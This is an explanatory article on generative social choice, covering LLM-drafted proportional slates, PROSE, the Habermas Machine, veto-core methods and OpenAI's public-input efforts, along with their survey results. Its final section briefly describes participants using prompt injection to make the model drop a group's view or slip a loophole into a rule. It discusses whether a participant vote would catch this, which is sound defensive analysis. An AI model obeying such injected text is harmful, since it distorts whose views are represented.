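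Another test in *Generative Social Choice* used 50 random draws of 80 of the 100 participants. The goal in each draw was to find a statement that at least 20 of the 80 would rate highly. With one group of ten neighbors, the statement's predicted 20th-highest rating was nearly perfect in about half of the draws but sometimes poor. Keeping the best statement from four such groups almost always brought that rating close to the maximum.

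All these scores are predictions, since no participant read the generated statements. If GPT-4o's predictions favor text in its own style, the win rates are too high. The 500-rating test cannot rule this out, because GPT-4o also wrote all five example statements in that test. The candidate with the highest predicted score also tends to be one whose score is an overestimate.

### The abortion survey

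Real ratings came from a second survey. Fish and colleagues ran both surveys on August 8 and 9, 2024, through Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. They selected each sample of 100 to match the US population by gender and 2020 presidential vote, though the participants were younger than average. For each survey they recruited 110 people and discarded a few responses that looked machine-written or careless.

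Process 1 produced five statements from the first 100 people's answers. Three are nearly identical and say that abortion should be legal and a woman's own decision. The fourth says it should be illegal in most cases. The fifth opposes abortion as a form of birth control but accepts it when the mother's life is in danger and, early in pregnancy, after rape or incest. The three-to-two split is plausible, since about 60 of the 100 participants had given their highest rating to one of the two pro-choice examples.

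For comparison, the researchers also gave GPT-4o all 100 people's answers in one prompt and had it write five statements directly. A new sample of 100 people then rated all ten statements in random order. For each slate of five, the researchers matched 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating.

| | Process 1 | Single prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who felt "exceptionally" represented | 54 | 50 |
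| People who felt "excellently" represented | 30 | 28 |
| People who rated their statement below "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Mean rating of matched statement (0 to 6) | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| Largest coalition with an objection | 5 | 9 |

In total, 84 people felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented by the Process 1 slate and 78 by the single-prompt slate. To look for violations of BJR, the researchers tested each slate against the statements on the other. An objection needs 20 people, but the largest coalition against the Process 1 slate was five people who preferred a total ban on abortion, and the largest against the single-prompt slate was nine people who preferred one of the pro-choice statements from Process 1.

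Both slates did well, and the gap between them is small. Fish and colleagues report no significance test for it in the text or the appendices. The totals alone can't show whether the gap is significant, because the same people rated both slates and the result depends on how many felt "excellently" represented by one but not the other. A sign test gives a p-value of 0.03 if six people felt that way only about Process 1's slate and none only about the single prompt's, but 0.18 if the counts were ten and four. The ratings are public, so anyone could run the test, but it would compare only these two slates, and either method might produce different statements on another run.

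The single prompt was also a weak baseline. It included the survey responses as background and instructions to write five different beliefs that people in the US might have, each worded so that as many people as possible would agree, but nothing about proportional representation. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the advantage comes from the voting procedure and how much a better prompt would have achieved.

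Matching people to statements after they have rated them is consistent with BJR, which only requires that a suitable balanced matching exists. However, it makes the figure of 84 hard to interpret as a measure of satisfaction, because most people are matched with one of their favorites out of five. Fish and colleagues point out that 5.31 is far above the survey's overall average rating of 2.74, but much of that difference would appear with any varied slate.

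The coalition test covers only five of the possible rival statements for each slate. One rival favored a limit based on the stage of pregnancy, a view missing from the Process 1 slate, and it attracted at most five objectors. That is mildly reassuring, but Fish and colleagues say they cannot conclusively establish that either slate satisfies BJR.

The 100 participants whose views Process 1 summarized never rated the resulting slate. A new sample did, which is a reasonable way to find out whether the slate suits the wider population, and arguably a harder test. But the theorem is about the original participants, and their ratings were only predicted.

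### PROSE

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia built the Proportional Slate Engine (PROSE) to work without a custom survey. It needs only some text from each person and a limit on total words. It also uses GPT-4o (the November 2024 version) and combines clustering and writing in much the same way.

Its discriminative query is different, because the researchers had noticed that language models rate short, generic statements too favorably. GPT-4o gives one score from 1 to 6 for how far the person would agree with the statement and another for how many of the person's specific points it contains. The predicted utility is

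agreement − (6 − specificity)/5,

so a statement with an agreement score of 5 and a specificity score of 1 gets 4.

The researchers tried PROSE on four sets of texts. Three sets each contain 80 online reviews of a drug: two cover a birth control pill, with different mixes of good and bad reviews, and one covers an obesity drug. The fourth contains comments by 41 people from a Polis discussion on improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. The researchers chose these people so that their suggestions overlapped. A slate could have up to 160 words for each set of reviews and 164 for Bowling Green, so each reviewer had a claim to two words and each Bowling Green participant to four.

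There were four baselines. "Contextless" is a single GPT-4o prompt that contains the topic and the word limit but none of the texts, and "zero-shot" adds the texts. Both prompts include an explicit request for a proportional slate. "Clustering" groups similar people and writes one statement for each group, with longer statements for larger groups in proportion to their size. "Unit cost" is PROSE with five statements of any length, as in the original framework. The table gives the mean utility on a scale from 1 to 6, followed by the share of 100 rival statements that revealed a violation of cBJR.

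| | Birth control, even mix | Birth control, uneven mix | Obesity drug | Bowling Green |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PROSE | 3.42, 19% | 3.87, 14% | 3.39, 10% | 3.54, 5% |
| Unit cost | 3.05, 31% | 3.11, 34% | 3.20, 20% | 2.76, 22% |
| Clustering | 3.14, 30% | 3.28, 23% | 3.02, 17% | 2.79, 37% |
| Zero-shot | 2.76, 65% | 3.10, 36% | 2.75, 39% | 3.06, 13% |
| Contextless | 2.58, 68% | 2.77, 41% | 3.15, 19% | 2.54, 32% |

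PROSE has the highest mean and the fewest violations on every dataset. Most of the differences in means are statistically significant, but for the obesity drug, the differences from unit cost (p = 0.224) and the contextless prompt (p = 0.053) are not. GPT-4o could therefore write a slate about that drug without any reviews in its prompt and score nearly as well as PROSE.

Every slate, including PROSE's, violated cBJR for some of the rival statements. The rivals all came from statements that PROSE had generated, and mostly left out, while building its own slate. PROSE had already checked its choices against many of them, which probably helped it. But the matching favored the two single-prompt baselines, because the researchers used the final scores to optimize it for them and kept PROSE's original matching. Optimizing PROSE's matching in the same way would typically have raised its mean by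 about 15%.

High-scoring slates were not always readable. The slate for the first birth control dataset has 14 statements, including "This pill works well after initial side effects settle down" and another that differs only in ending with "subside". The last statement is just "Disappointing." PROSE starts at the highest rating level, where a short statement often satisfies a few people completely. Once PROSE has removed those people, a longer statement that would have suited the whole group no longer has enough supporters.

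The runs took 31 to 65 minutes and used 9.6 to 25.4 million input tokens, or at least 120,000 per person represented. The unit-cost version used about a fifth as many tokens.

All the utilities and violations in the table come from a separate GPT-4o prompt, and no person rated any of these slates. The model reasons step by step about what a statement omits or contradicts before it gives a score. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia avoided using PROSE's own discriminative query as the judge because PROSE selects statements to do well on it. But the judge is still the same model, and they put "independent" in quotation marks in their conference slides.

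"Generative Social Choice" tests both prompts against real votes by 51 Polis users from Bowling Green. For 84% of the users, each prompt gave a higher average score to five statements the user had voted for than to five the user had voted against. This test is fairly easy because it averages over several votes and only requires telling approval from disapproval, while the table depends on differences of a few tenths of a point.

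The researchers calculated how far apart the two averages were for each user. These gaps had a correlation of only 0.13 between the two prompts, which the researchers take as evidence that the prompts are relatively independent. The low correlation makes it less likely that PROSE won by exploiting errors it shares with the judge. But two precise measures of the same opinions should agree about which users have the larger gaps, so it may also mean that at least one prompt is noisy. The researchers did not run a similar check on the drug reviews, which make up three of the four datasets.

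## Public input into AI, and the choice between one statement and several

### OpenAI's grants and the chatbot survey

In May 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments with democratic ways to decide what rules AI systems should follow. One grant partly funded the work on generative social choice. In its call for proposals, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), OpenAI asked applicants to build a prototype, try it on at least 500 people and publish the results. It listed possible policy questions and encouraged ones that could not be answered with a yes or no. The results would not bind OpenAI, which cared more about improving the process than about the answers.

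From the list, Fish and colleagues chose the question of how far assistants such as ChatGPT should adapt to a user's tastes. On November 1 and 2, 2023, they surveyed two samples of 100 US residents, fewer people in total than OpenAI had asked for. The first sample described their views in free text and rated six example rules that GPT-4 wrote. Process 1 then produced five statements, each containing a rule, a short justification and an example. The second sample rated how well each statement captured their full opinion, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("perfectly").

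The researchers then matched 20 people to each statement to maximize the total rating. Of the 100 people, 75 felt "perfectly" represented by their matched statement and 18 "mostly". Nobody had rated another statement on the slate higher than the one they were matched to.

These ratings nearly prove that the slate satisfies balanced justified representation (BJR) for the second sample, even against statements that nobody has written. People who gave their matched statement the top rating could not belong to a coalition that violates BJR, so its 20 members would have to come from the other 25. At least 13 of them would already have felt "mostly" represented. Because BJR applies one threshold to the whole coalition, all 20 would have to rate the same new statement "perfectly". Fish and colleagues think a violation is unlikely, and six more top ratings would have made it impossible.

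Four of the five rules concern privacy or users' control over their data. The fifth says that chatbots should not give false or misleading information. The repetition surprised Fish and colleagues, who read the first sample's answers by hand to check that the model had not invented the agreement. They found that 61 people had raised privacy or data security, 38 had raised user control, and 72 had raised at least one of the two. They argue that 72 people can plausibly justify four of the five places on the slate. Truthfulness came up in 48 responses, 32 of which also raised privacy or control. The other 16 are roughly in line with truthfulness getting one place.

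The survey included no rival slate, so it cannot show that the voting procedure was responsible for the high ratings. One of GPT-4's example rules was that chatbots should always let people opt out of personalization. GPT-4 wrote this rule without seeing any participant's answers, yet 49 people in the first sample rated it "perfectly". A slate written from the question alone might also have done well, as the single-prompt slate later did in the abortion survey.

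OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) summarized what the ten teams had learned. Many found that public opinion changed often, sometimes from day to day. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI. In one project, a small group always felt strongly that assistants should not refuse certain questions, and it strongly disagreed with the outcomes of majority voting. In discussing the tension between reaching consensus and representing diverse opinions, OpenAI described generative social choice as a way to show a few key positions while finding some common ground.

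### Public input on the Model Spec

OpenAI also announced a "Collective Alignment" team, which would build public input into its models and run pilots with the grant teams' prototypes. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a study of the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts. A reasoning model ranked the same responses according to the Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

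Researchers and an automated system each turned these disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) released the criteria for good responses that participants in the same study had written or rated. The full version has about 15 criteria per prompt, some of which contradict each other. The core version keeps at most four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt, and the researchers warn that it often reflects the dominant views among participants. The two versions predicted people's rankings of new responses about equally well. However, this accuracy is an average over all participants, so it could hide less accurate predictions for a minority whose criteria the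 core version leaves out.

According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), public feedback has led to many changes to the spec, and some of that feedback came from efforts to gather democratic input. Staff from across the company approve the final text. None of these accounts of the Model Spec mentions generative social choice, and there seems to be no public record of another developer using it to set a model's rules.

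### When only one policy can apply

A slate does not determine which policy a developer should adopt. This hardly matters for the chatbot rules, because a developer could follow all five. The statements on the abortion slate contradict each other, so nobody could turn them all into one law. A developer could sometimes offer conflicting statements as alternative settings, and OpenAI has raised the possibility of several defaults that reflect different value systems. But some rules have to be the same for everyone, such as whether a model will help with a dangerous request.

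The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues presented in *Science* in 2024, is designed to find a single statement that a group can share. As Chooi and colleagues describe it, members first write down their opinions. A specially trained language model then drafts 16 group statements, another model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting method called the Schulze rule picks a winner. The system repeats this to get four winners. The members rank those four themselves, and the Schulze rule picks the final statement. Tessler and colleagues found that groups using the system moved toward a common position.

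Chooi and colleagues doubt that the Schulze rule is right for finding common ground. If one statement beats every other in head-to-head comparisons, the rule selects it, even if each victory is only 51 to 49. Suppose a model drafts 99 neutral summaries, which voters regard as interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. The insulting summary wins if a slight majority prefers it to the neutral ones. Tessler and colleagues did find that minority opinions influenced the winning statements on average across their experiments, but this doesn't guarantee influence for any particular group.

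### The proportional veto core

Chooi and colleagues instead use Moulin's proportional veto core, which gives every coalition a veto in proportion to its size. Statements are random draws from a fixed distribution D, which can depend on the model and the prompt. With n participants, a coalition T blocks a statement a if there is a set of statements S for which both of these hold:

- every member of T prefers every statement in S to a
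- μ(S) > 1 − |T|/n + ε

Here μ(S) is the probability that a random draw from D belongs to S, and ε is a margin of error. The ε-proportional veto core contains every statement that no coalition blocks. With ε = 0, any 2% of participants who prefer all the neutral summaries to the insult can block it, because those summaries make up 99% of the statements and a coalition of that size needs to prefer more than 98%.

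Suppose ten people consider ten equally likely statements. Six people rank them from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), and the other four rank them in reverse order. With ε = 0, the six can block a statement if they all prefer at least five others to it, which removes statements 6 to 10. The four can block a statement if they all prefer at least seven others to it, which removes statements 1, 2 and 3. Statements 4 and 5 remain. The Schulze rule would pick statement 1, which the four like least.

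Moulin proved that, with a finite list of options, proportional vetoes always leave at least one option in the core. According to *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020), they leave the smallest core of any veto system with this guarantee. With infinitely many statements, the core can be empty when ε = 0. For example, if everyone always prefers a longer statement, no statement is in the core because a longer one always exists. Chooi and colleagues prove that, for any ε above 0, a randomly drawn statement has at least an ε chance of being in the core.

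Their algorithm for finding such a statement is short:

1. Draw τ statements from D.
2. Pick a participant at random, ask which of the remaining statements they like least, and delete it.
3. Repeat the second step until one statement is left.

To see why this works, suppose that a group T of the sampled participants all prefer every statement in S to the survivor. Each of them deleted a different statement they liked less than the survivor, so S contains none of those |T| statements. S doesn't contain the survivor either, so it has at most τ − |T| − 1 statements, which is too few to block. The rest of the proof shows that, with enough draws, the sampled people are close enough to the full population and the sampled statements are close enough to D.

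The required number of draws is

τ = (8/ε²) · log[(32/(ε²δ)) · log(32/(ε²δ))],

where δ is the allowed probability of failure. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this gives about 10,800 statements and almost as many questions to participants. The size of the population does not matter. Chooi and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid growth of order 1/ε² in either number.

Producing a good statement is much easier than recognizing one. With probability at least 1 − δ, log(1/δ)/ε draws contain a member of the core, so 30 draws are enough for the same ε and δ. By this formula, the 16 drafts in one round of the Habermas Machine have a 95% chance of containing a statement in the core for ε ≈ 0.19, though the Schulze rule may not select it.

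Nobody can read 10,800 statements and name the worst. The algorithm can instead use comparisons between two statements, but it would need about 58 million. A language model would have to predict most of the answers, and the theorem does not account for errors in those predictions.

Chooi and colleagues tested much smaller samples in a simulation. For each of six topics, GPT-5 mini played 100 voters with different personas, wrote a statement for each voter and ranked all 100 statements as each voter would. The researchers gave the voting rules only 20 voters and 20 statements. They also had a GPT model write new common-ground statements from different amounts of information. They scored each result by its critical ε, the smallest ε at which the statement belongs to the core for all 100 voters and the original 100 statements. A lower score is better. The table shows the average scores for abortion,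 including those from a second test with only conservative voters.

| | Mixed voters | Conservative voters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Veto rule | 0.0008 | 0.0013 |
| Schulze rule | 0.0108 | not reported in the main comparison |
| GPT, topic only | 0.0103 | 0.2775 |
| GPT, topic and 20 statements | 0.0055 | 0.2313 |
| GPT, topic, statements and rankings | 0.0030 | 0.1980 |
| GPT, topic and voters' personas | 0.0030 | 0.1065 |
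| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.1751 |

The Schulze rule's score is more than ten times the veto rule's, but only about one percentage point. So in this simulation, the Schulze rule rarely chose a statement far from common ground, though it doesn't guarantee this. The results for conservative voters are more worrying. When the GPT model had no information about who was voting, its statements did worse than a random choice from the conservatives' own, probably because they were compromises suited to the general public. The effect was weaker on several other topics, and all the voters were simulated, so real conservatives might react differently.

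The guarantee also depends on the distribution D. Suppose 60% of participants want abortion to be legal and 40% don't, but 90% of the statements that the model drafts favor legal abortion. If everyone prefers all the statements on their own side, the 60% can block every statement against legal abortion, while the 40% can only influence which of the statements for it survives. Whoever chooses the model and the prompt therefore has some control over the outcome. Chooi and colleagues say the distribution must be broadly acceptable to the voters, and suggest writing each statement from the point of view of a randomly drawn participant.

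### Fairness while the text is being written

In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2026) try to reduce the language model's control over the candidate statements. They object that the Habermas Machine applies a fair vote only after a model has written the candidates, and that the original generative social choice method asks a model for the best statement and assumes the model produces it. In both cases, nobody can see which trade-offs the model made while writing.

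Blair and Larson's method builds a statement one token at a time. Each participant has a personalized language model, for example one with their opinion in its prompt. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The possible continuations form a tree, and each complete path through the tree is a statement. A participant's utility for a statement is the product of the probabilities their model assigns along its path. In Blair and Larson's illustration, one person wants solar power and the other wants nuclear power.

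| Ending of "We should..." | Solar supporter | Nuclear supporter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| invest in clean energy with a diverse portfolio | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| invest in clean energy prioritizing solar | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| go nuclear | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| wait and see | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Blair and Larson look for the single statement with the highest utility for the least satisfied participant. In this example, that is the diverse portfolio. They search the tree by looking a few tokens ahead or by keeping several promising beginnings at once. In their tests, these searches gave the least satisfied participant a better result than the Habermas Machine did.

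They also offer a lottery over statements, with a stronger guarantee. Write Uᵢ(p) for participant i's expected utility from a lottery p. The lottery is in the "ex-ante core" if there is no coalition S and other lottery p′ for which

(|S|/n) · Uᵢ(p′) ≥ Uᵢ(p) for every i in S,

with a strict inequality for at least one member. In other words, a coalition of 40% cannot do better by taking a 40% chance to run its own lottery and getting nothing otherwise. Blair and Larson choose the lottery that maximizes the product of everyone's expected utilities, because such a lottery is always in this core. They then generate text with the probabilities that produce it.

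A fair lottery can still produce a divisive statement. Suppose two people have utilities of 0.8 and 0.1 for one statement, 0.1 and 0.8 for another, and 0.3 each for a compromise. The best lottery is a coin toss between the first two, because it gives each person an expected utility of 0.45. This lottery never selects the compromise, which would win if the rule were to pick the single statement with the highest minimum utility.

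The lottery also requires a list of every path in the tree. Blair and Larson's demonstration has three choices at each of four steps, which gives 81 statements. Fifty steps would give about 7 × 10²³. If a general-purpose model shortlists the tokens to keep the tree manageable, that model still influences which statements are possible. The measure of utility is questionable too, because people can agree with a sentence they would be unlikely to write. Each extra token lowers a statement's probability or leaves it unchanged, so the measure favors short statements.

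### What a vote by participants would catch

Whether a process produces one statement or several, people may reasonably ask why they should accept a language model's summary of their views. Fish and colleagues worry about biased models, participants who hide instructions in their answers ("prompt injection"), and the lack of transparency, which they consider perhaps the biggest challenge. They suggest adding stages in which people take part directly, such as the second round of the chatbot survey, where a new sample rated the slate without a language model. A stricter safeguard is to have participants rate the slate alongside statements they wrote themselves, and to reject the slate if the ratings show a violation of BJR.

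The vote can catch serious omissions, whatever their cause, without anyone having to work out what went wrong inside the model. Suppose the model is producing a slate of five statements for 100 people, and a prompt injection makes it omit a view that 25 of them share. If one of those 25 has written a statement that 20 of them rate highly, and those 20 rate everything on the slate poorly, the slate fails the vote.

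But if the same 25 people each describe their view differently, and no version appeals to more than 15 of them, the slate passes even though a better-written statement might have united all 25. The safeguard therefore works worst for groups that have not yet found common wording. People's ratings of the slate can partly make up for this. If at least 81 of 100 people can be matched to statements they give the top rating, with 20 people per statement, no missing statement could unite a large enough coalition.

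A slate that is biased against smaller groups can also pass. It could ignore 15 people completely, or include a statement that insults them, as long as enough other people like it. The proportional veto core can protect a group of that size from an insult if the group prefers almost everything else the model might write. BJR offers no such protection, because it entitles people to representation but doesn't let them keep a statement off the slate.

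Subtly manipulating a statement might not reduce its support. If a participant gets the model to add a loophole to a popular privacy rule, 20 people may still rate the rule highly because they agree with the rest of it. The vote would reveal the problem only if they noticed the loophole and cared about it.

The vote also gives participants a new way to manipulate the outcome. Any 20 people can defeat a slate by giving all five statements the lowest rating and one rival the highest, whatever they really think. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), which studies how voters might block options they do not consent to, likewise assumes honest votes and leaves strategic voting to future work. A process with this safeguard needs a plan for what happens after a rejection, or an organized fifth of the participants could stop any decision.

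The number of ratings is another difficulty. If each of 100 participants contributes one statement, everyone has to rate 105 statements. With 1,000 participants, a complete vote would require about a million ratings. Asking each person to rate only some of the statements would reduce the work, but the check could then miss a coalition. Neither survey tried the safeguard. The chatbot survey had no rival statements, and GPT-4o wrote all the rival statements in the abortion survey.

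Fish and colleagues also describe a process in which people and language models both propose statements in every round and participants vote to choose the winner. This would give people more control over the wording but take much more of their time. Even then, participants would not control which question they answer or whether anyone acts on the result. For the grants, OpenAI wrote the list of suggested questions, and its staff still decide what goes into the Model Spec.
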